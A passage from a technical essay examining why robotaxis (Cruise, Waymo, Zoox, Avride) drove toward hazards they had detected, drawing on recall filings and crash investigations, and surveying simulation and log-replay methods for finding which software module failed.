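California's vehicle code requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to exercise all due care, and the driver "shall reduce the speed of the vehicle or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Koopman reads this as requiring the robotaxi to slow down while the pedestrian was in its lane, and he believes the duty applies even when the cars have a green light. Before the log was public, he argued in *Safety Analysis of Two Cruise Robotaxi* (2023), a post on his Safe Autonomy blog, that the car had probably not slowed, because Cruise would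 have taken credit for it. The logged speeds later confirmed that it had not.

Koopman's reading of the law is plausible but not certain. The words "or take any other action" could allow a driver to protect a pedestrian without slowing, and Cruise could argue that the robotaxi never endangered her when she first crossed its lane. The police cited both the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian, and judged the driver most at fault. Still, a planner that followed Koopman's reading would have approached the crosswalk more slowly and had more time to respond when she came back into its lane.

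### What the evidence leaves out

Cruise chose Exponent, and Exponent relied on Cruise's data, whose accuracy it could not guarantee. But its engineers inspected the car and reviewed the recorded forecasts and motion plans frame by frame, so they saw much more than the public can. Cruise blacked out large parts of their report before releasing it, including most of the description of the planner. Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise concealed even the number of cameras on the car, and describes Exponent as known for working with defendants.

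SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the state commission in *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024) that the two reports were not an accurate or complete account of the crash, but it did not identify particular errors in the timeline. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. On that assumption, admissions against Cruise's interest, such as the missed chance to brake at 0.78 seconds, are more credible than statements that excuse the company.

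The software estimated that the pedestrian was moving at 2.6 mph (4 km/h) when the Nissan hit her, so she had apparently started walking again after her pause. Cruise redacted her direction, which is especially important for judging the forecasts. Koopman thinks she may have been heading back toward the kerb she had come from, which would have taken her across the robotaxi's lane. If so, her movement was another reason to forecast that she would re-enter the lane, and the software's forecast that she would stay out of it needs a separate explanation.

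The published version also omits the probabilities of the two forecast paths and the scores of the trajectories that the planner rejected. Exponent's statement that the software did not consider a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian is strong evidence that the software gave this collision no weight. The statement doesn't show what probability the software assigned to each path, or how close the planner came to slowing for another reason.

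The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), did not settle the matter. Two weeks after the crash, it began investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA said the reports that prompted the investigation involved cars encroaching on people who were in the road or about to enter it.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation in January 2025, covers 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five of these ended in collisions, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA found that the car "took avoiding action" in all five but could not avoid the pedestrian. If the five include the San Francisco crash, as they presumably do, NHTSA applied that description to a car that slowed by half a mile per hour before impact.

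Cruise had recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023, but only to change what the cars did after a collision. The company said that with the update, the robotaxi would have stayed where it was after hitting the woman. By the time NHTSA closed the case, Cruise had stopped operating and none of its automated cars remained on public roads. The agency made no finding on whether the software should have slowed the car when it forecast that the Nissan and the pedestrian would be in the same place.

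## What operators and regulators have filed: hazards given too little priority, 2024 to 2026

Investigations as detailed as those into the Tempe and San Francisco crashes are rare. Recall reports are more common, and some contain a company's explanation of why its cars drove toward something they had detected. A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or equipment must file a "Part 573" report with NHTSA, covering the number of vehicles, the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Robotaxi companies own their fleets and have often installed the new software before they file, so their cars seldom have to return to a garage for a recall.

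### A wrong forecast, twice in a few minutes

One of Waymo's recalls concerned a forecasting error. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the central turn lane, but the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind, and its front left side touched the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured.

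Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software may have wrongly predicted the towed pickup's motion. The report does not describe the forecast path. But the defect arose when a towed vehicle was persistently out of line with the one towing it, so the software probably predicted that the pickup would swing back into line and clear the lane. If so, the planner had no predicted collision to act on, and a higher collision penalty would have made no difference. Waymo fixed the problem with new software, which it finished installing in January 2024.

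### The pole and the damage score

Five months after the tow truck incident, another Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. The car was empty and nobody was hurt. This time the software had detected the pole, which was in the car's intended path.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

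1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no "hard road edge" between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. No other object near the pole would have made the car keep away.

The company does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. A car needs such an estimate to drive through leaves or over a plastic bag without braking. In a cost function, the score could multiply the collision penalty. Suppose hitting a solid object with a score of 1 carries a penalty of 100 points, and the software gives the pole a score of 0.03. The penalty for hitting the pole is then 3 points, even if the collision is certain. If pulling over somewhere else carries a penalty of 5 points, the car drives into the pole.

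With these invented numbers, raising the basic penalty from 100 to 1,000 would make the car avoid the pole, but also every plastic bag with the same score. It would be better to correct the score. The planner may have compared its options correctly and still chosen badly because perception had supplied a wrong estimate of the harm. A cost function that accounts for severity can make better choices than one with a fixed collision penalty, but only if its severity estimates are accurate.

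The other conditions help explain why the problem was not found earlier. A hard road edge on the map, or a fence or parked car beside the pole, would normally have kept the car away from the pole regardless of the pole's score. Waymo updated both the software and the map within about two weeks of the crash. It describes the software change only as an improved response to poles and similar permanent objects, so the change may have corrected the score, reduced the planner's reliance on it or done something else.

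A later recall, for collisions with gates and chains across the road, is much harder to classify. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes these collisions to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". It covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Some may have resembled the pole crash, while in others the software may have barely detected a thin chain.

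### Water that the car detected and drove into

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. TTNews, a transport news outlet, reported that this happened in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through and "proceeded at reduced speed".

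The company describes the defect similarly, saying that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow but not stop for such water. The software therefore responded to the hazard, but not strongly enough. No other road user was involved, so the car only had to predict whether it could get through.

The report does not explain why the software did not stop the car. The software may have underestimated the chance that the water was impassable, or given too little weight to the consequences. It may also have treated stopping in a fast lane as dangerous because a driver behind might not expect it. That would fit the company's reference to higher-speed roads, but so would recognising the water too late for a comfortable stop. Braking at 3 m/s², a car needs about 53 m to stop from 40 mph and only about 21 m from 25 mph. The recorded distance at which the car detected the water and its planned speeds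 would help to separate these explanations.

As an interim remedy, starting on the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This is a sensible precaution, but it did not change how the car decides what to do, so a car that meets unexpected water may still make the same choice. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report once there was a full remedy. Waymo told TTNews that it was working on "additional software safeguards", but it does not appear to have filed a final remedy by early December 2026.

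A similar recall by Zoox two months later has a different explanation. In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into the scene of an active fire hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard and tried to steer away. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Unlike Waymo's car, which had detected the water before driving into it, the Zoox car may not have detected the smoke until it was inside the scene.

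### Construction zones and "other freeway hazards"

Waymo's June 2026 recall concerns cars that entered freeway construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo reports that the cars did not recognise the signs, so these were failures of perception. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes those entries to the software wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

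The company's wording leaves unclear how many of the seven cars had recognised the zone and what the other hazards were. A car might, for example, have moved between the cones to avoid a vehicle that was cutting in. Entering a closed lane could be the right choice if the alternative were a crash, provided the car then slowed down. But the defect as described includes driving "at speed" inside the zone, which is harder to justify.

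Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events. When it first reported the recall on 17 June, Waymo promised to improve how its cars avoid construction zones and detect that they are inside one. According to the amended report of 2 July, all its driverless cars by then had software that recognised the zones better, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards and reduced speed when the car might be in one.

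The last change is the most useful when the software is unsure, because a car that slows down when it *may* be in a construction zone has some protection even if the software never becomes certain and the planner still ranks another hazard higher. In the San Francisco crash, holding speed would have been a similarly modest response.

### Moving off in front of a school bus

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A child may step out from in front of the bus, where an approaching driver can't see them. A planner that responds only to forecast collisions would have no reason to brake until the child came into view, so the car has to stop for the bus itself.

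In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a software feature meant to keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The software could classify the waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and would then start the car moving to clear the way.

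The feature had existed before without causing this problem. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software began classifying waiting cars as blocking priority vehicles.

A change in forecasting can reverse a decision even when the penalty weights stay the same. In a hypothetical case, blocking a priority vehicle carries a penalty of 20 points and passing the stop arm carries 8. If the software puts the probability of blocking at 10 per cent, the expected penalty for waiting is 2 points, so the car stays put. If a new forecasting method raises that probability to 60 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 12 points and the car passes the stop arm.

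The recall thus involves both a questionable forecast and a bad ranking of priorities. Restoring the old forecasting method might have stopped the incidents, but it would still have allowed the car to pass a stop arm whenever it predicted with enough confidence that it was blocking another vehicle. Waymo changed the ranking so that the software no longer puts moving out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for an active school bus. The company installed the remedy between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

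In December 2025, the month Waymo filed its report, Zoox recalled its software for a somewhat similar fault. Its vehicles had crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections in 62 instances, sometimes stopping in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several root causes, including "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic". A manoeuvre meant to keep the car out of some drivers' way could therefore put it in front of others. Mislabelled double-parked vehicles and unexpected route changes caused some of the 62 instances, and Zoox does not say how many each cause accounts for.

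### Did the school bus remedy work?

The 12 citations were only part of the school bus problem. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about a letter in which the Austin school district cited 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses. She asked whether the company had a software fix and planned to recall the cars. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the district counted five violations after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November. Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved cars that didn't yet have it.

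An incident on 12 January 2026 can't be explained that way. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

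In this case, the software correctly stopped the car, and a person's wrong answer set it moving again. Nothing in the preliminary account suggests that the software was trying to get out of the bus's way. Even if the remedy had worked as intended, the car would still have passed the bus. But the design also let one mistaken answer release the car while the stop arms were in plain view. Requiring the car's cameras to confirm that the signals were off would have guarded against that mistake, although a car that misread the lights might then wait a long time.

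The investigators date the exchange to 12 January, but news accounts are less clear. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) mentions it directly after a second incident, on 14 January, and a reader could easily link it to that one. The investigators have not published a comparable description of the second incident, and no public source shows how many of the other cars moved off on the advice of remote staff. US senator Edward Markey (2026) complained in a letter to NHTSA that the industry was "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators" and asked the agency to investigate remote assistance.

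On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts that at nearly three-quarters of the vehicles the company owns. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report, the agency opened the query mainly because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. The agency will also try to find out what caused the incidents.

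Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The blog adds that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

The two statements can both be true. Most of the incidents came after the remedy, so the violations did not stop, but they may still have become less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while the period since includes most of a school year. If there were nine incidents a month for two months and then three a month for nine months, 27 of the 45 would come after the remedy, even though the monthly rate fell by two-thirds.

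Waymo's answer has a similar weakness, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, and far fewer school buses run during the summer holidays. Eight months without a citation is still encouraging, especially in Austin, where buses carry cameras that photograph passing vehicles. But it is little help in understanding the incidents between November and March, which are central to judging whether the original remedy worked.

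Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can trust a company's assurance that a problem is solved. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report gives no figure. Human drivers do it too, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's.

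NHTSA's count does not separate the other violations after the remedy by cause. If they began with a wrong answer from remote staff, better training or a stricter procedure might prevent them. If the cars still moved off to clear the way, Waymo did not fully correct the ranking. If the cars failed to recognise the flashing lights, changing the ranking could not have helped.

### Avride and "inappropriate assertiveness"

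Avride's self-driving cars carry passengers in Dallas through Uber, with a human operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into the company after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped or slow traffic ahead or for vehicles entering their lane, and hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. The agency wrote that this "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

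"Assertiveness" describes how the driving looked on video, and the agency's opening document contains nothing about forecasts. A car could look equally assertive if it failed to detect the other vehicle, wrongly forecast that the other driver would make room, or gave too small a penalty to a collision it had predicted.

Avride recalled its software in August. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the problem to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the ADS could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". High confidence is equally consistent with a mistaken forecast that the other driver would yield and a failure to detect the other vehicle. Avride also says some of the manoeuvres were abrupt swerves in response to a developing conflict. In those cases, the car may have been avoiding one hazard when it moved toward another.

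The remedy is a better clue, since it includes preventing a lane change when the software has identified a potential conflict. This suggests that the old software could identify a conflict and change lanes anyway. If so, avoiding conflicts was a soft constraint, and Avride has made it a hard one. But the recall report is also consistent with Avride having added a check that finds conflicts the old software missed.

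It is also unclear when the problem was fixed. Avride says that three updates, released between January and March 2026 and fully installed by 27 April, solved it. Avride also writes that NHTSA's investigation cited 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026, five more than the agency's own total. Some of these incidents therefore happened while the updates were being introduced, and the report does not give the software version in each car. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026) describes the recalled software as anything older than the first January update, whereas Avride's report covers everything before a release of 14 July, which added a collision warning for the operator.

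The recall covers only sideways movements. But in several of the crashes that prompted the investigation, the car failed to slow for something in front of it, and these crashes are at least as relevant to whether a planner ignored a hazard it had forecast. Avride does not explain them in its report.

### What a company means by "prioritise"

| Recall | Vehicles | Had the software detected the hazard? | What took priority, according to the company |
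|---|---|---|---|
| Towed truck (24E-013) | 444 | Yes, but it forecast the wrong motion | Nothing stated |
| Pole (24E-049) | 672 | Yes | The intended path, because the damage score was low |
| Gates and chains (25E-034) | 1,212 | Unclear | Nothing stated |
| School bus (25E-084) | 3,067 | Yes | Getting out of a priority vehicle's way |
| Flood (26E-026) | 3,791 | Yes | Nothing stated |
| Construction zone (26E-035) | 3,871 | Not in Phoenix; unclear in the Bay Area | Avoiding other freeway hazards |
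| Avride lane changes (26E-059) | 223 | Not stated | Nothing stated |

The vehicle numbers count every car with the affected software or capability, not just the cars that made the mistake. The rise from 444 to 3,871 mainly reflects the growth of Waymo's fleet. It doesn't mean the later defects were more dangerous or more frequent.

None of the recall reports includes a cost term, a weight or the score of a rejected trajectory, so it is unclear what "prioritise" means in the software. It could refer to the weights in a cost function, like those in the formulas examined earlier, to the order in which the software checks a list of conditions, or to the behaviour of a neural network that has no separate weight for school buses. Waymo's description of the school bus defect reads more like a rule that the car should move if it is blocking a priority vehicle. An engineer would change a number to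 fix a weight, reorder the conditions to fix a rule, or retrain a neural network.

The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but it is empty or marked "not reported" in all six Waymo reports in the table. In some of them, the description of the defect partly explains the cause. The school bus report explains it fairly fully, while the flood report describes only what the car did.

Companies have reason to word these reports carefully, because regulators, journalists and opposing lawyers will read them. Koopman's advice on the Cruise reports, to trust admissions more than excuses, is useful here too. Waymo had little to gain from disclosing that its car had detected the flood water and driven on, or that a change to its forecasting software had led cars to pass school buses. Its assurance that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a school bus deserves more caution,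 because it makes the defect sound less dangerous and Waymo gave no data to support it.

The reports are also an incomplete sample, because a company can correct many faults in routine updates without deciding that they require a recall. Waymo filed the pole recall within three weeks of the crash, but it filed the gates and chains recall more than two years after the first of those collisions and over four months after the new software had reached the whole fleet. Readers cannot tell from the reports what other problems arise when a car gives one hazard a higher priority, although companies have also had to recall cars for needless hard braking.

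The records that could settle these questions probably exist. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before Waymo filed the school bus recall, NHTSA asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned paths and the predicted trajectories of other road users. It also asked Waymo to explain each decision and the role of remote staff, and to state whether the car had detected "a potential or actual collision" in each incident. The public recall report contains none of those records.

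## Replay and simulation: finding which module failed

To work out why a car drove toward a hazard, engineers need the records that NHTSA requested from Waymo, which include planned paths alongside forecasts. Engineers can use these records to find the first module whose output went wrong, then correct that output in a simulation and see whether the crash still happens.

### Reading the log

Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) hits a cyclist who rides out of a driveway and across its lane. The car slows only in the last 0.3 seconds and is still doing about 35 km/h at impact.

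The engineers first have to put all the records on one clock, because the planner and the brakes may run on different computers. Here the brake computer's clock is 0.4 seconds fast, so the uncorrected log shows the brakes responding 0.6 seconds after the command, when they actually responded after 0.2 seconds. That error would lead the engineers to look for a fault in the brakes. They can calculate the correction from an event that every computer records, such as the jolt of the impact.

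In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Staff often write the incident report after a truck has stopped, so the time they note can be several minutes late. The study's diagnostic tool therefore searches the log for the last moment when the truck was working normally and the first error, and builds its timeline around those two points.

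Once the clocks are aligned, the engineers choose a moment when gentle braking would still have prevented the collision. Three seconds before impact, the hypothetical car was about 36 m from the cyclist's path.

| Question | Log at 3.0 seconds before impact |
|---|---|
| Was the software tracking the cyclist? | Yes, as a cyclist, without a break for the past second |
| Did a forecast path cross the car's planned path? | Yes. It gave a 60% chance of riding across the lane and 40% of stopping at the kerb |
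| Did the planner generate a braking candidate? | Yes, braking at 2.2 m/s² and stopping 3 m short |
| How did the cost function score it? | 23 points, against 18 for holding speed |
| Did the car carry out the chosen plan? | Yes, it held its speed |

A "no" to any of the yes-or-no questions would point to a different fault. If the planner never generated a braking candidate, changing the weights could not have made it brake. If it chose to brake and the car didn't slow, the engineers would look for a rule that withheld the command, or a fault in the controls or the brakes. Here every earlier step worked, so they examine the individual cost terms. This planner multiplies the probability of a collision by a weight of 30.

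| Time before impact | Candidate | Collision | Comfort | Lost progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s (60% chance of crossing) | Hold speed | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| | Brake at 2.2 m/s² | 0 | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| 1.2 s (95% chance of crossing) | Hold speed | 28.5 | 0 | 0 | 28.5 |
| | Brake at 5.2 m/s² | 0 | 20 | 14 | 34 |

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted with near certainty that the cyclist would cross, but the car would now have had to brake more than twice as hard, and holding speed still had a lower total than braking. The planner never selected braking. A separate collision checker ordered full braking half a second before impact.

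Many logs contain only the trajectory the planner chose, so engineers can't answer the third and fourth questions directly. The published records of the Tempe and San Francisco crashes have this gap. A company can sometimes fill it by recomputing the decision. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from 2016 that saves the complete internal state of a software component at the moment of failure. A developer can reload that state and step through the code line by line, with the same values the car had.

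### Changing one thing at a time

Reading the log gives the engineers a suspect. To test it, they rerun the scene with one change.

They might first replace the forecast with what the cyclist actually did. At 3.0 seconds, the chance of crossing becomes 100 per cent, the penalty for holding speed is 30 points, and the planner brakes. They could then restore the original forecast and raise the collision weight from 30 to 45. The penalty for holding speed is now 27 points, and the planner brakes again. Either change would have prevented the crash, so the two tests don't show whether the forecast or the weight was at fault.

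But a 60 per cent forecast isn't wrong just because the cyclist crossed. If the software's probabilities are accurate, four in ten cyclists who look like this one will stop at the kerb. The planner, however, would brake gently only if the probability of a collision was above 77 per cent (23 divided by 30). When both experiments are repeated at 1.2 seconds, the planner still drives on with a perfect forecast, because the penalty is 30 points for holding speed and 34 for braking. With the higher weight, the penalty for holding speed is about 43 points, and the planner brakes.

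*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) presents DVCA, a tool that automates this kind of substitution. DVCA reruns a simulated crash with ideal versions of the modules. The simulator has every road user's current position and future path, so it can supply perfect detections and forecasts. It can also supply the car's exact location and simulate perfect control by moving the car exactly along its plan.

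Nobody can supply a perfect planner, so DVCA tests the planner by elimination. If the crash still happens when every other module is perfect, the tool attributes the crash to the planner. Otherwise, it replaces the other modules one at a time until a replacement prevents the crash.

DVCA then looks for the last output of that module that, if corrected, could have prevented the collision. A one-minute run may contain 600 forecasts. The tool reruns the scenario with perfect forecasts from the halfway point onward. If the car avoids the collision, the tool tries a later starting point, and if not, an earlier one. About ten reruns narrow the 600 forecasts to one. For a faulty planner, the tool instead picks the first plan that breaks a driving rule, such as keeping a safe distance.

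In tests with real bugs from open-source driving software, DVCA identified the right module and the right message every time. Across these bugs and faults planted by the researchers, it found the right message in more than 98 per cent of cases, within 20 minutes. The results are impressive, but every crash had a known fault. DVCA would probably get the cyclist case wrong. The planner brakes in time when given perfect forecasts from the start, so the tool would attribute the crash to the forecasting module's uncertainty rather than to the planner. A fairer test would keep the forecast at 60 per cent and run the scene many times, with the cyclist crossing in six runs out of ten, to measure how often the planner's choice ends in a crash.

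Recomputing a single decision also does not show what the car would have done next. The planner might start to brake, receive a slightly different forecast a tenth of a second later and release the brakes. The engineers therefore have to rerun the whole scene in closed loop.

In a plain replay, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle now stops for the cyclist, a car that was following 10 m behind it in the recording will drive into it. Engineers can replace the recorded drivers with simulated ones that react, but simulated drivers may brake more dependably than real ones, as the tests of merging showed. Running both versions is worthwhile because, if the higher weight prevents the crash with the cyclist in only one, the result depends on an assumption about people that engineers can't confirm from the log.

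Simulations don't repeat exactly. Shaw and colleagues report that the order in which an operating system runs its tasks can change how the driving software behaves. Wan and colleagues found that two runs of the same scenario produced messages at different times and positions, so they matched messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration instead. Before changing anything, engineers should rerun the original software several times to check that the crash comes back. If it happens in only six of ten unchanged runs, one safe run with a new weight is weak evidence that the change fixed it.

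### Talos and Skynet

On 3 November 2007, eleven driverless vehicles competed in the Urban Challenge, a race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA on a closed course at a former air base in Victorville, California. About four and a half hours in, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Land Rover, Talos, collided at low speed with Cornell University's Chevrolet Tahoe, Skynet, but both finished the race.

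The two teams then compared their logs and wrote a joint account (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*), which companies rarely do. MIT also put Talos's race logs online with software for viewing them.

Skynet reached an intersection first. Its software wrongly placed an obstacle in its lane, so it braked, reversed about a car's length and then crept forward again. Talos pulled out to pass it on the left. As Talos turned right onto the next road, Skynet started moving at about 1.5 m/s, and the two collided.

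Talos had detected Skynet, but its software treated an object as moving only if it was going faster than 3 m/s. The team had set this threshold high because walls and parked cars can seem to move as a sensor passes them. Skynet was below the threshold, so Talos treated it as a cluster of stationary objects and did not forecast its motion. Talos therefore did not ignore a predicted collision when it began to pass. If Skynet had been going faster than 3 m/s, Talos's software would have marked the road ahead of Skynet as off limits, and Talos would have given way.

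Skynet failed for a different reason. It had tracked Talos approaching from behind, but its planner ignored Talos because it was outside Skynet's lane boundary. The sensors on Skynet's side couldn't measure speed, so it began tracking Talos as a moving object again only a second before impact. It never changed its speed or heading. Fletcher and colleagues consider the collision inevitable by then, because Skynet had concrete barriers on its right and Talos on its left. Braking might still have prevented it, since a car braking at 3 m/s² from 1.5 m/s stops in about 0.4 m, and the teams found that Talos would have got past if Skynet had stayed still.

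Both teams concluded that lane limits had too much influence compared with closeness to another vehicle. In Talos's planner, the left edge of the lane was a hard constraint, while passing close to Skynet only added a penalty. Talos therefore squeezed through the gap and turned right, toward Skynet, so it could enter the next road at a shallow enough angle to stay in its lane.

The gap closed as Skynet moved forward. At 0.55 seconds before impact, Talos's planner had no safe path left. Its emergency procedure braked as hard as allowed and kept the steering from the last workable plan, a right turn. Talos slowed only from about 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s before it hit Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues recommend that in an emergency, a planner treat the lane edge as a soft constraint and concentrate on avoiding the collision.

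The strict lane limits had made sense when the teams chose them, because in a qualifying test the vehicles had to get into their lane quickly to avoid heavy oncoming traffic. The road where they collided was one-way, so leaving the lane briefly would have been much less dangerous, but the planners gave staying in the lane the same priority. Waymo's recalls for school buses and construction zones also involved priorities that were sensible in some situations and wrong in others.

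A separate bug had made Talos's lane 3 m too wide on the left. Without the bug, Talos would have waited behind the vehicle following Skynet and never reached the gap. The collision depended on the bug, the speed threshold, the lane limits and Skynet's own errors. The teams worked this out from the logs and their knowledge of the code. Their finding about the lanes convincingly explains the path Talos chose, but they don't describe rerunning the scene with softer lane limits to test whether that would have prevented the crash.

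### Collisions that other weights would have prevented

Some collisions happen whatever the planner does, for example when another car swerves into the ego vehicle from a metre away. DVCA would attribute such a crash to the planner, because it still happens when every other module is perfect. Researchers looking for bad planning have to filter these cases out.

In *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020) worked with an industrial planner that lists possible paths, scores them with a weighted cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. They call a collision avoidable if the same planner, with different weights, completes the same scenario without a collision.

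The search for such collisions uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of a set of attempts and varies them to produce the next set. Each attempt consists of a traffic scenario and an alternative set of weights. The best attempts are those in which the original planner's drive is much more dangerous than the alternative's and the weights have changed as little as possible.

These two aims conflict, as the cyclist case shows, because the smallest change that alters the decision is not the safest one. Raising the collision weight from 30 to 36 makes the planner brake, but only 1.2 seconds before impact, so it has to brake hard and has no margin for a delay in the brakes. Raising the weight to 39 makes it brake gently, starting 3.0 seconds before impact.

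In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues compared a combined search, which varies the scenario and the weights together, with a two-step search, which looks for a collision first and then for better weights. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, sometimes when the two-step search found none, because the first step could settle on crashes so severe that no weights would have prevented them.

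The new weights may also prevent one crash but not the others. In follow-up work, the group searched for weights that prevent several collisions at once. They concluded that no single set was best and built a version of the planner that adjusts its weights to its surroundings as it drives. This agrees with the highway tests of Biswas and colleagues, where weights fitted to ordinary traffic worked badly in difficult scenarios. But a planner that adjusts its own weights is harder to diagnose afterwards, because the log must also record which weights applied at each moment.

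Calò and colleagues' definition of an avoidable collision depends on the planner as well as the scene. If the planner never generates a candidate that brakes hard enough, no weights can prevent the crash, and the method will class it as unavoidable even if an ordinary driver could have stopped. New weights might also prevent a crash without improving the car's response to the hazard, for example by making it drive slightly slower from the start so that it reaches the junction after the other vehicle has gone. Checking whether the two runs first differ before or after the collision is forecast would help identify such cases.

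Other researchers have approached the same boundary from the side of the traffic. Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, steer simulated vehicles toward crashes that the car only just fails to avoid, by searching for the lowest value of

R = (1 + s)(v² + t²)

Here v is the relative speed at impact, s is the share of the car's side that is hit, and t is the shortest time to collision, which is zero in a crash. A glancing contact at 2 m/s that covers a tenth of the side scores 4.4, and a full-width crash at 10 m/s scores 200. The search favors the glancing contact because a small change in braking or steering would have prevented it.

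*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from simulated drives that ended safely. Its tool picks out near misses and reruns those few seconds with small changes to the surrounding traffic. It found 124 per cent more failures than choosing moments at random, and 64 per cent more than an earlier failure predictor. Both methods are good at producing revealing scenes, but neither identifies the module at fault.

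More recent work tries to define avoidability without relying on one planner. *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026) sets formal conditions that separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. With such a standard, a tester could attribute a crash to the planner even if no choice of the planner's weights would have prevented it.

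### Forecast errors that change the plan

If the forecast appears to be at fault in the log, engineers need to know whether the error was large enough to matter. The usual measure is the average distance between the forecast path and the real one, so a one-metre error toward the ego vehicle's lane counts the same as a one-metre error away from it.

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, weight each error by its effect on planning:

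weighted error = (1/N) · Σₐ f(gₐ) · error(a)

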